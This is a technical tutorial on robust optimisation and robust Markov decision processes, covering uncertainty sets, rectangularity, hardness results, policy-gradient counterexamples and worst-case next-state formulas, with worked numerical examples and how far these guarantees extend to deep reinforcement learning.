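# Robustness guarantees from convex optimisation and how far they carry over to deep reinforcement learning

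## Robust optimisation, robust decision processes and deep reinforcement learning

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematics for making decisions that hold up when some of the numbers in a problem are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of values those numbers might take, called the uncertainty set, without assigning probabilities to them. She then picks the decision that performs best, or stays within its limits, under the worst values in the set. In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time. Robust reinforcement learning combines the two and aims to train an agent that still does well when the world differs from the one it trained in. For example, a robot trained in a simulator may have to walk on a real floor with less grip.

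Robust optimisation can often guarantee that a decision is safe over the whole uncertainty set. The proofs rest on assumptions such as convexity, and their first extensions to sequential decisions covered problems small enough to write in a table. Many of today's agents use neural networks and face far larger problems, so how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which assumptions each proof needs.

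### One uncertain constraint

A planner must decide how many units of two products to make with b machine hours available. If the vector x holds the quantities and the vector a holds the hours that each unit of each product needs, the plan must satisfy the linear constraint a·x ≤ b. The planner has only an estimate ā of a, but she assumes that the true a lies within distance ρ of it. She wants an x that satisfies the constraint for every such a, which amounts to infinitely many constraints.

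They collapse into one. Write a = ā + u, where u is an error of length at most ρ. Then a·x = ā·x + u·x, and only the last term varies. It is largest when u points in the same direction as x and has the full length ρ (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and its value is then ρ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. So the plan is safe for every a in the ball exactly when

ā·x + ρ‖x‖ ≤ b.

With ā = (1, 2), x = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the estimate alone gives ā·x = 11. The length of x is 5, so the safety margin is 0.5 and the left side rises to 11.5. The worst a in the ball is (1.06, 2.08), which gives exactly 11.5. A factory with 11.2 hours would pass the check at the estimate but could still run out of time, while 11.5 hours is enough for any a in the ball. If each coefficient may instead be off by up to 0.1 independently, the set is a box, the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, and the left side becomes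 11.7. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) tabulates such margins for several common sets.

This worked for three reasons. First, the constraint is linear in the uncertain quantity a, so finding the worst a means maximising a linear function. Second, the ball is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and it is simple enough for the maximum to have a formula. Third, the decision enters the new constraint through ‖x‖, which is a convex function, meaning that its graph never lies above its chords. The safe plans therefore form a convex set, so when a solver minimises a linear cost over them, any local minimum it finds is also global.

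Of these, convexity of the uncertainty set is the easiest to give up. Between two points, a linear function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points, so replacing the set with its convex hull leaves the robust problem unchanged. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) proves this for linear programmes in general. Linearity matters more, and *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) surveys what happens without it. A quadratic constraint with a single ellipsoid of uncertainty still has an exact convex reformulation. If the uncertainty set is a polyhedron instead, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Even when the original problem is convex, its robust version is intractable in general.

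The guarantee also depends on the choice of set. A small set may leave out the true a, but enlarging it makes the plan more conservative. To guide this choice, Bertsimas and colleagues report a result of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. If the errors in the coefficients are independent, bounded and symmetric around zero, an ellipsoid of radius Ω protects the constraint with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω²/2), which is about 98.9% at Ω = 3. For a constraint with a hundred terms of equal size, guarding against all the errors reaching their maximum at once would require a margin more than three times as large as the one for Ω = 3.

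### Decisions over many steps

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the system is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The system moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the agent collects a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, which in the simplest case assigns one action to each state. Its discounted return R(π, P) is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. The value function v(s) is the expected return starting from state s.

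The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation,

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], with the sum over next states s′.

The Bellman update turns this equation into an algorithm. It starts from any guess for v, computes the right side for every state, replaces the guess with the result and repeats. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 rounds. An update with this property is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that taking the maximising action in each state at that fixed point is optimal from every starting state, even compared with policies that remember the whole past.

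Working through values is necessary because the usual tools of convex optimisation do not apply directly to the return. Grand-Clément points out that the return need not be concave in the policy or convex in the transition probabilities. Over two steps, it already contains products of the action probabilities in one state with those in the next, and longer horizons bring longer products. The Bellman update, however, covers only one step at a time, and over one step everything is linear in P.

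In practice someone has to estimate P from data. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate, the nominal model, with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition models and solves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

A robust policy is often pictured as facing an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst model in the set. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, this adversary changes which policy is best. From a start state, the agent moves to a good state, where the reward is 1, or a bad state, where it is 0, and then goes back to the start. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p. If a policy's overall chance of reaching the good state is q, its return with discount factor γ is γq/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74q at γ = 0.9. If p is estimated at 0.65, always taking action 1 looks best, with a return of 3.08. But if p could be anywhere from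 0.4 to 0.9, the same policy may return as little as 1.89. Choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, for a return of 2.37. No policy can guarantee more, because p might be 0.5, where the two actions are equally good. Compared with always taking action 1, the coin toss returns about 0.7 less if the estimate is right and about 0.5 more in the worst case.

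Two groups worked out the theory at about the same time. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report whose journal version is Iyengar (2005), attached a set of next-state distributions 𝒫(s, a) to each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, treated the problem for finitely many states and actions; their earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, presents it as a game between a controller who minimises cost and "nature", which maximises it. In terms of rewards, both arrive at the robust Bellman equation:

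v(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

The inner minimisation is the factory problem again. It looks for the worst point of a linear function over a set, with next-state probabilities in place of machine hours. The update remains a contraction, and for well-chosen sets it costs little more than the ordinary one. The step from this equation back to the max-min problem needs one further assumption, rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action. (The coin toss above protects the agent only because a single p governs both actions.)

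### What neural networks change

Exact updates require a list of states short enough to go through in full. Iyengar mentions the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth of that list as the state gains variables, and restricts his paper to problems where this growth is not an obstacle. Deep reinforcement learning is used for the problems he leaves out. A walking robot's joint angles and velocities are a few tens of continuous variables, and a small camera image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056. Even with only ten cells per variable, a table for twenty variables would need 10²⁰ entries.

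Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with neural networks, functions that alternate linear maps with simple nonlinear ones and have thousands or many millions of adjustable weights. One network, the policy, may map the state to an action, and another may estimate v. The agent usually has no list of transition probabilities either. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, contrasts this black-box approach with classical control, where the designer reasons from the physics of the system. The agent runs its policy, usually in a simulator, records what happens, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the value estimates more consistent with each other or to increase the sampled return.

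Deep reinforcement learning weakens each part of the earlier argument. A value network satisfies the Bellman equation only approximately, and training checks it only at the states the agent visited. The return depends on a policy network's weights in a nonconvex way, so training may settle on a policy that is only locally optimal. The samples come from the nominal model, and there may be no data for other models in the uncertainty set. Even where the simulator can be changed, the changes are often made to physical quantities. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes many studies in which the next state depends on uncertain parameters such as mass or friction. The expected value of the next state is linear in the transition probabilities but generally not in friction, so finding the worst friction is no longer the easy inner problem of the robust Bellman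 equation. A policy trained this way may still be robust, but the earlier proof no longer guarantees it.

### Perturbed dynamics, rewards and observations

Papers on robust reinforcement learning differ in what they perturb. Some perturb the dynamics, so that the same action in the same state leads somewhere else, as happens when the floor is more slippery than in the simulator. Robust MDPs were built for this kind of uncertainty. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes that connection explicitly and notes that deep methods often implement it through a second, adversarial policy that applies forces or shifts physical parameters. Some authors treat perturbed actions as a separate category. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a version by Tessler and colleagues in which a corrupted action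 replaces the intended one with a fixed probability. This version also changes the dynamics, because the intended action then leads to a different mixture of next states.

Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain dynamics. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way as the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that the return is the sum over all s and a of μ(s, a) times the expected reward for taking a in s, and that with known dynamics the achievable μ form a polytope, a convex set with flat sides. The return is therefore linear in the rewards. If the vector of expected rewards may lie anywhere within distance ρ of an estimate r̄, the factory calculation applies unchanged and the worst-case return is μ·r̄ − ρ‖μ‖. Maximising this over the polytope is a convex problem. When the dynamics are uncertain, the polytope changes with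 P, so this approach does not carry over directly.

Observation errors change what the agent sees without changing the environment itself. If a faulty sensor reports s̃ when the true state is s, the agent takes the action its policy prescribes for s̃, but the environment transitions from s. An ordinary robust MDP policy offers no protection against this, because it is designed for an agent that observes the true state at every step. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for testing robust agents, can alter the environment's dynamics and reward function, and can separately place an "observation-disruptor" between the environment and the agent. The disruptor can falsify the reward signal as well as the state, so training can go wrong even when the true reward is what the designer intended.

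### Theorems, certificates and test scores

Claims that a policy is robust also differ in what they guarantee. The strongest is a theorem about the true worst case. For a finite robust MDP that meets the assumptions, solving the robust Bellman equation gives a policy and a lower bound on its return that holds for every model in the set. No other policy has a higher guaranteed return. The guarantee does not extend to models outside the set. If the set is a statistical confidence region, there is some probability that it excludes the true model, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

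A certificate is a bound computed for one particular trained network. It might establish that no error of up to 0.01 in any sensor reading changes the chosen action in a given state, or that the total return stays above some figure. Computing the bound does not require knowing how the network was trained, and the certificate does not rule out a better network. The bound can also be loose, because computing it exactly often takes too much computing time.

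The third kind of claim is a score under the perturbations that the testers tried, such as a range of friction values or an attack trained to lower the policy's score. The testers may have missed a worse perturbation, so a high score under attack could be due to a weak attack rather than a strong policy.

For a fixed policy and set of perturbations, a certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected return, and the score under an attack gives an estimated upper bound. Suppose a certificate guarantees an expected return of at least 400 for some controller, and the strongest attack so far reduces it to 700. The worst case is then between 400 and 700, up to sampling error in the test. Stronger attacks or tighter certificates can narrow this range.

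## Letting the adversary choose separately in each state

In the robust Bellman equation, the adversary picks the worst next-state distribution separately in each state. In the original max-min problem, the adversary picks one complete transition model, and a choice that hurts the agent in one state may help it in another. The rectangularity assumption removes this difference.

An uncertainty set 𝒫 is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of separate sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each state and action. Any combination of next-state distributions, one from each set, is then an allowed model. An s-rectangular set is a product over states only. Each state s has its own set 𝒫ₛ, and each member of 𝒫ₛ lists a next-state distribution for every action in s. Such a set can link the distributions for different actions in the same state, but not those in different states. The coin-toss example is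 s-rectangular because p governs both actions in the start state and nothing in other states. Grand-Clément gives a simple test based on hybrids of two models in the set, where a hybrid copies some states from one model and the remaining states from the other. The set is s-rectangular exactly when every such hybrid also belongs to it.

### One small problem for each state

Suppose first that the policy π is fixed and the only question is how badly it can do. If π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, the worst-case update replaces v(s) with

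min over Pₛ in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(s, a) Σ Pₛ(a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], with the inner sum over next states s′.

This update is a contraction for the same reason as the ordinary one. If two guesses for v differ by at most δ in every state, then for any Pₛ the updated values differ by at most γδ, because the probabilities average the differences and γ shrinks the average. This holds for every Pₛ, so the minima over Pₛ also differ by at most γδ. The update therefore has a unique fixed point, which we call w.

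Applying the ordinary Bellman update for π under any model P in 𝒫 to w gives at least w in every state, because w comes from a minimum over all the allowed choices in each state. The update is also monotone, meaning that raising the input values never lowers the output values, so repeating it never lowers the values. They converge to the values of π under P. Hence π earns at least w under every model in 𝒫, which makes w a lower bound on the true worst case.

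Let P* be the model formed by choosing, in each state, a Pₛ that attains the minimum. The ordinary update under P* leaves w unchanged, so the value of π under P* is exactly w. If 𝒫 is s-rectangular, it contains P*, and w is the exact worst case from every starting state at once. If 𝒫 is not rectangular, P* may lie outside it, and then w is only a lower bound on the worst case.

Only this last step uses rectangularity. If someone treats a set as rectangular when it is not, the resulting policy still achieves at least the computed value under every model in the real set, though it may be more cautious than necessary.

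Grand-Clément describes the same argument as an MDP played by the adversary, whose "action" in state s is the choice of Pₛ and whose reward is the agent's loss. Picking a model from a product set amounts to picking one action per state, which is just what a deterministic policy does. The agent's own choices already have this form, since it can set its action probabilities in each state separately. The best policy therefore also comes from one small problem per state:

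v(s) = max over π(s, ·) min over Pₛ in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(s, a) Σ Pₛ(a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the inner minimum splits further into one minimum per action. The agent then chooses the weights in an average of fixed numbers and puts all the weight on the largest, so a deterministic policy is optimal. With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise. In a two-state example with whole-number rewards and γ = 1/2, Grand-Clément finds that the best stationary policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Algorithms can only approximate such a policy, but Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, restate a theorem that gives a polynomial running time for any s-rectangular set described by linear and convex quadratic constraints.

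### Where the set must also be convex

The argument for a fixed policy does not require a convex set. Each state's problem is linear in Pₛ, so replacing 𝒫ₛ with its convex hull leaves the minimum unchanged, as in the factory example. Grand-Clément shows that convexity is also unnecessary for finding the best policy when the set is (s,a)-rectangular. Convexity does matter for s-rectangular sets, because an agent with memory can beat every stationary policy when the set is not convex.

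Suppose now that p in the coin-toss example is either 0 or 1, so that one action always leads to the good state and the other never does, and the agent does not know which is which. Among policies that ignore the past, tossing a coin at every visit is still the best, with a guaranteed return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent that remembers the past can toss the coin once, see which state it reaches, and take the right action from then on. Its expected return is 4.29 for either value of p.

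If p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this advantage disappears, because p might be 0.5 and the past then gives no useful information. The general proof is similar. It uses Sion's minimax theorem, which allows the max and min to be swapped when, for example, the objective is linear in each side's choice and both sides choose from compact convex sets. The full return does not meet these conditions, but the problem in a single state does. Rectangularity makes it possible to combine the single-state swaps into a saddle point, which is a policy and a model that are each the best reply to the other. Against that fixed model, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, where remembering the past doesn't help, so the stationary policy is optimal among all policies.

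### What independence costs

Suppose an agent passes once through two states. It earns 1 with probability θ in the first state and 1 with probability 1 − θ in the second, where θ is the same unknown number between 0.4 and 0.6 in both. Without discounting, its expected total is θ + (1 − θ) = 1.0 whatever θ is, so the true worst case is 1.0.

The smallest s-rectangular set that contains these models, called the rectangular hull, lets θ differ between the two states. The adversary then sets θ to 0.4 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, so the agent expects 0.4 from each and the worst case falls from 1 to 0.8. With n such pairs of states, the true worst case is n and the rectangular one is 0.8n. The error can also change decisions. An agent that maximises the rectangular worst case would accept a sure 0.9 in place of each pair, which loses 0.1 per pair under every model in the original set.

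A shared unknown can also make the best action in one state depend on another state. In a one-step problem adapted from Grand-Clément, p may be anything from 0 to 1. The best action in state A has an expected reward of 1 − p. In state B, a safe action has a reward of 0 and a risky one has an expected reward of 2p − 1. An agent that is certain to start in B should choose the safe action, because the risky one could have an expected reward of −1. If the agent instead starts in A or B with equal probability, it can do better by choosing between the two actions in B with a fair coin. Its expected reward in B is then p − 1/2, which exactly offsets the effect of p in A, so its expected return is 1/4 for every p. Always choosing the safe action in B guarantees only 0, since p might be 1. The robust Bellman equation treats the uncertainty in B separately from the uncertainty in A, so it cannot represent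 this offset.

Physical uncertainty often has this shared form. A robot carrying a payload of between 4 and 6 kg has one unknown number that affects every state. In the rectangular hull, the payload may weigh 6 kg whenever the robot climbs and 4 kg whenever extra weight would improve its grip. No real payload changes weight like this, and a policy that prepares for it may move more slowly than it needs to. The loss in performance depends on the task. If a heavier payload is worse in every state, the adversary chooses 6 kg everywhere and the rectangular answer is exact.

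Rectangular sets can also be unnecessarily large when the uncertainty comes from limited data. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball, which limits the combined estimation error across all states, with the smallest rectangular set around it. The ball's share of the volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. For example, a ball fills 79% of the cube around it in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. Most of the cube is near its corners, where many estimates are badly wrong at once. The difference in volume shows how many implausible models the rectangular set adds, though it does not translate directly into lost return. Li and colleagues also point out that, with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets for an estimated model are ellipsoids, which are not rectangular.

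### Two models are enough to make the problem hard

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be intractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that deciding whether a policy's worst-case value exceeds a given number is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a general polyhedron.

Grand-Clément presents a proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. The proof uses n towns joined by one-way roads. The agent has no choices to make and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town, where it starts. The adversary sets the probability of each road out of each town and tries to keep the agent away from home. A constraint links the towns by requiring the probabilities on the roads into each town to sum to 1 as well. The agent then takes at most n steps on average to return home, and its discounted return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reach this lower bound only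 if there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The uncertainty set is convex, and the adversary's objective would be easy to minimise without the constraint on incoming roads.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the set contains only two transition models. Evaluating a given policy is easy in that case, because one can solve two systems of linear equations and take the worse answer.

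The proof for deterministic policies uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two piles with equal sums. At step t the agent chooses between two actions. Under the first model, one action has a cost equal to the t-th number and the other has zero cost, while under the second model the costs are reversed. The agent's choices therefore divide the numbers into two piles, one for each model, and the total cost under a model is the sum of its pile. The worst case is the larger sum. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the agent can achieve a worst case of 8 by putting the 8 in a pile of its own. The lowest achievable worst case equals half the total exactly when an even split exists, and no known algorithm can quickly decide for every list whether one does.

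An agent that may randomise could avoid solving the partition problem by tossing a coin at every step. Li therefore adds a second decision to each step, and a penalty that is zero only if the agent makes both decisions without randomising. Finding the best randomised policy then also requires solving the partition problem, at least among Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and the time.

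Li also gives an instance in which local search can settle on a bad policy. Let q be the probability that the agent takes the second of two actions at the first step. If the agent then acts optimally at the second step, its worst-case cost is the smaller of q and 1 − 2q. This cost is 0 at q = 0, rises to 1/3 at q = 1/3 and falls to −1 at q = 1. A method that starts near q = 0 and makes small improvements will move to 0 and stay there, although q = 1 gives a much better policy.

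The problem can be hard with only two models if the set lacks structure, whereas it can be easy with infinitely many if the set is s-rectangular. (Two models that differ in only one state do form an s-rectangular set.) These are worst-case results, so a particular pair of simulators may still be manageable.

### Which sets dynamic programming can handle

Dynamic programming here means finding worst-case values as the fixed point of an update that treats each state separately. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only s-rectangular uncertainty sets, which include the (s,a)-rectangular ones, allow this for all reward functions.

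The reason is a property called simultaneous solvability. In the worst-case update, the adversary solves a separate minimisation problem in each state, and the method gives the right answer when a single model in the set solves all of them. In the two-state example, the solution is θ = 0.4 in the first state and θ = 0.6 in the second, so no single model works. A set might avoid such conflicts for a particular reward function. But if rewards can depend on the next state, they can be chosen to make the adversary's objective in each state any linear function. The set must then contain a joint solution for every combination of these objectives, so its convex hull must be a product.

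Grand-Clément and colleagues say that, despite the theorem, approximation methods or algorithms built for one particular kind of set may still solve problems that dynamic programming cannot.

The best-known attempt to keep dynamic programming without full independence is the factor model, also called r-rectangular. It assumes that every next-state distribution is a blend of r unknown distributions w₁, …, w_r, the factors:

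P(s, a, ·) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ.

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, non-negative and sum to 1, and the adversary chooses each wᵢ from its own set. Changing one factor wᵢ affects every state where its weight is positive, so the states are no longer independent.

If the reward depends only on the current state and action, dynamic programming still works. In each state the adversary minimises Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) (wᵢ·v), where wᵢ·v is the average value of the next state under factor i. Since the weights uᵢ(s, a) are never negative, the adversary picks the wᵢ with the lowest wᵢ·v, which is the same in every state. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) proves that some optimal robust policy is then stationary and deterministic, and that the order of the max and min can again be exchanged. Optimal policies for s-rectangular sets, by contrast, sometimes have to randomise.

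If the reward also depends on the next state, the adversary must minimise wᵢ·(r(s, a, ·) + γv), and the solution can differ between states. In an ordinary MDP one can remove this dependence by averaging the reward over next states in advance, but here that average depends on the unknown probabilities.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also found that whenever dynamic programming works for a non-rectangular set under this restriction on rewards, some rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case value. For the factor model, one such set is the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. Factors may still be a sensible way to describe what can be learned about the transitions from data, since there are fewer unknowns to estimate, but the resulting worst case is no less pessimistic than the hull's.

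### Solving non-rectangular problems in other ways

A policy gradient method does not need a Bellman equation for the whole problem. It finds the worst model for the current policy, changes the policy slightly to do better against that model, and repeats. In ordinary MDPs, such methods can reach the best policy even though the return is not concave, because the return has a property called gradient dominance. This means that a policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most a constant times the improvement estimated from its gradient. A policy is therefore optimal if its gradient indicates that no small change would improve it.

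Several papers claimed that the robust problem has the same property for any compact uncertainty set, provided the agent may start in any state, so that none goes unvisited. They concluded that a method with access to the exact worst model gets within ε of the best policy in on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that the claim is false. In their counterexample, which has three states, two actions and two transition models, always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505, but every small change to that policy makes it worse. If the method starts there with a small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves by more than 3η. Kitamura and colleagues also prove that for finite sets of models it is NP-hard even to find an approximately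 optimal policy, so a better choice of step size cannot fix the problem in general.

These results cast doubt on the most ambitious algorithms for non-rectangular sets. Li and colleagues propose two ways to evaluate a fixed policy. The first adds random noise to the adversary's gradient steps so that the search can leave local optima. It finds the true worst case but is inefficient. The second is efficient but approximate, and its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. A third algorithm combines evaluation with policy updates, and they claim that it finds an ε-optimal policy in on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations. That claim relies on a gradient dominance result carried over from games between several learning agents. The known counterexamples do not directly refute the claim, because they use finite sets and the evaluation methods assume a convex one. But they do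 show that gradient dominance cannot be taken for granted, so the guarantee for non-rectangular sets is best treated as unsettled.

Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions that restore gradient dominance. One is that every policy has a unique worst-case transition model. The other is that a robust action-value function exists, which is true for (s,a)-rectangular sets and factor models. They leave the s-rectangular case open. Li shows that the uniqueness condition is very restrictive when the set of models is finite. One can change any policy gradually into any other, and if the worst model switched along the way, two models would tie at some point. So if the worst model is always unique, it is the same for every policy, and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

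Kumar and colleagues instead study an uncertainty set shaped like a ball. It contains every model within distance β of the nominal one, with the distance measured over all states and actions together by an Lp norm (p = 2 gives the usual Euclidean distance). The adversary therefore has a single budget to divide among all states and actions. Each way of dividing it gives an (s,a)-rectangular set, so the ball is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets.

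For each division b of the shared budget, the worst model subtracts a multiple of one common vector k from every next-state distribution, and b sets the multiple. The adversary therefore only has to choose b and k, and Kumar and colleagues express the loss entirely in terms of quantities computed from the nominal model. The shared budget can restrict the adversary much more than the rectangular hull does. If 100 states matter equally and p = 2, an even division gives each state β/10, while the hull allows the full β in every state.

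The method also assumes that β is small enough for every point in the ball to be a valid transition model. If the nominal model gives some next state probability zero, even a tiny step in the wrong direction makes that probability negative. The assumption therefore fails for a deterministic simulator and for most large problems, where nearly all transitions are impossible. Kumar and colleagues argue that the standard hardness proof does not apply to their balls, because it needs a set with many separate linear constraints, but this does not by itself prove that the problem is easy. The dual form evaluates a given policy, and to improve that policy they rely on the general convergence claim for policy gradients that Kitamura and colleagues have since refuted.

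### Static and dynamic adversaries

So far the adversary has been static, choosing one model before the agent starts and keeping it throughout. A dynamic adversary may choose a new model from 𝒫 at every step, after seeing what has already happened. In the first version of the paper on hardness, Li writes out the equations for this case and notes that dynamic programming solves them for any compact set. Their solution also solves the static problem on the rectangular hull, so assuming rectangularity is equivalent to letting the unknown parameters change over time.

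If the uncertainty set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, the two adversaries lead to the same worst-case value. The adversary's problem is then itself an MDP, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice between visits to the same state.

The static and dynamic worst cases can differ when the set is not rectangular. In the two-state example, the static adversary must keep one θ and the agent expects 1.0, while the dynamic adversary switches θ from 0.4 to 0.6 between the states and reduces this to 0.8. The two can also differ when the set is rectangular but not convex. In the coin-toss example with p equal to 0 or 1, the first visit reveals a static adversary's choice of p, and an agent with memory earns 4.29. A dynamic adversary can change p before each later visit, so what the agent learned no longer helps and it can guarantee only 2.37.

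The right choice depends on whether the uncertain quantity changes during a run. A payload's mass stays fixed, so the static problem describes it accurately and the dynamic one is pessimistic. Gusts of wind keep changing and are closer to the dynamic problem. A simulator poses the static problem if it fixes an unknown friction coefficient before each episode, and the dynamic one if an adversary can reset the coefficient at every step. The exact worst case of the dynamic problem is still a valid lower bound for the static one, but a score against an adversary that has not found the worst sequence of changes is not guaranteed to be one.

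## Computing the worst next-state distribution

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary solves a separate minimisation problem for each state and action. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state and action, and let p be the nominal distribution over next states. The adversary then chooses the distribution q in 𝒫(s, a) that minimises the average next-state value, Σ q(s′) v(s′). The robust Bellman update needs this minimum for every state and action in every round, so it has to be quick to compute.

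For example, if three next states have values 10, 5 and 0, and the nominal model reaches them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected next-state value is 6.5.

### One number instead of a whole distribution

Most papers let q be any distribution within a radius ρ of p, measured by some distance. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for four common distances. Each formula replaces the search over q, which has one unknown per next state, with a search over a single number.

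The total variation distance between p and q is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the average falls to 5.5. In general, the worst-case average is

max over τ ≥ min v of E[min(v, τ)] − ρ(τ − min v),

where E is the average under p and min v is the lowest value of any state. To see why, cap all values at τ. The capped values lie between min v and τ, so moving ρ of probability lowers their average by at most ρ(τ − min v). Every τ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the best τ makes the bound exact. The best τ is the value of the last state from which the adversary takes probability. At ρ = 0.1 this is 10. At ρ = 0.6 the adversary empties the best state and takes another 0.1 from the middle one, so τ is 5 and the worst case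 is 1.0.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ q(s′) log(q(s′)/p(s′)). If the adversary pays a price η per unit of divergence, it minimises Σ q(s′) v(s′) plus η times the divergence. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the worst q is proportional to p(s′)e^(−v(s′)/η), which shifts probability smoothly from high values to low ones. Substituting this back gives

max over η ≥ 0 of −η log E[e^(−v/η)] − ηρ.

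The chi-square divergence is Σ (q(s′) − p(s′))²/p(s′), and its formula is

max over τ of τ − √((1 + ρ) E[(τ − v)₊²]),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the radius is small enough that no probability reaches zero, this equals the ordinary average minus √ρ times the standard deviation of v.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the states are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn p into q. The worst case is

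max over η ≥ 0 of E[min over y of (v(y) + η·dist(s′, y))] − ηρ.

Here η is the penalty per unit of distance, and the adversary moves probability from s′ to another state y only if the drop in value is at least η times the distance between them.

In the example, the radius that lowers the average from 6.5 to 5.5 is different for each of these sets. The last row assumes that the three states lie one unit apart on a line, in order of value.

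| Distance | Radius | Worst probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 |
| KL | 0.0315 | 0.390, 0.319, 0.290 |
| Chi-square | 0.0656 | 0.385, 0.330, 0.285 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 (among others) |

Equal radii therefore do not mean equally severe perturbations, as Huang and colleagues also point out. In a small problem with a known p, any of the four searches is fast. A large problem has too many state-action pairs to solve for even one number separately for each, though a network can learn that number as a function of the state and action.

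### Estimating the minimum from samples

A deep reinforcement learning agent usually sees only samples from p, often just one next state for each state and action it visits. The ordinary Bellman update still works with single samples, because the average of v(s′) over many of them approaches E[v]. The worst-case value is not a simple average, so averaging v(s′) in the same way gives the wrong answer.

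If the agent treats the one next state it saw as the whole distribution, the KL formula reduces to v(s′) − ηρ, which has its maximum, v(s′), at η = 0. Over many visits the agent's targets average 6.5 whatever the radius, so it learns the ordinary, non-robust value. The chi-square formula fails in the same way, with τ = v(s′). Sampling two next states per visit helps somewhat. At the KL radius in the table, the targets then average 5.99, so the drop from 6.5 is about half of the intended reduction.

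Total variation keeps some robustness with one sample because its formula includes the lowest value of any state. The target is 0.9v(s′) plus 0.1 times that lowest value. It averages 5.85, which is again optimistic compared with the true worst case of 5.5. All four worst-case formulas are convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality the sampled version is on average at least as high as the true worst case.

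Part of the trouble is that the agent chooses τ or η afresh for every sample. For total variation, it is enough to fix τ in advance for each state and action, since the rest of the formula is then a plain average. For chi-square, the square root remains. One next state gives an unbiased estimate of the quantity under the root but not of the root itself. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, remove it with the identity

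√z = min over u > 0 of z/(2u) + u/2.

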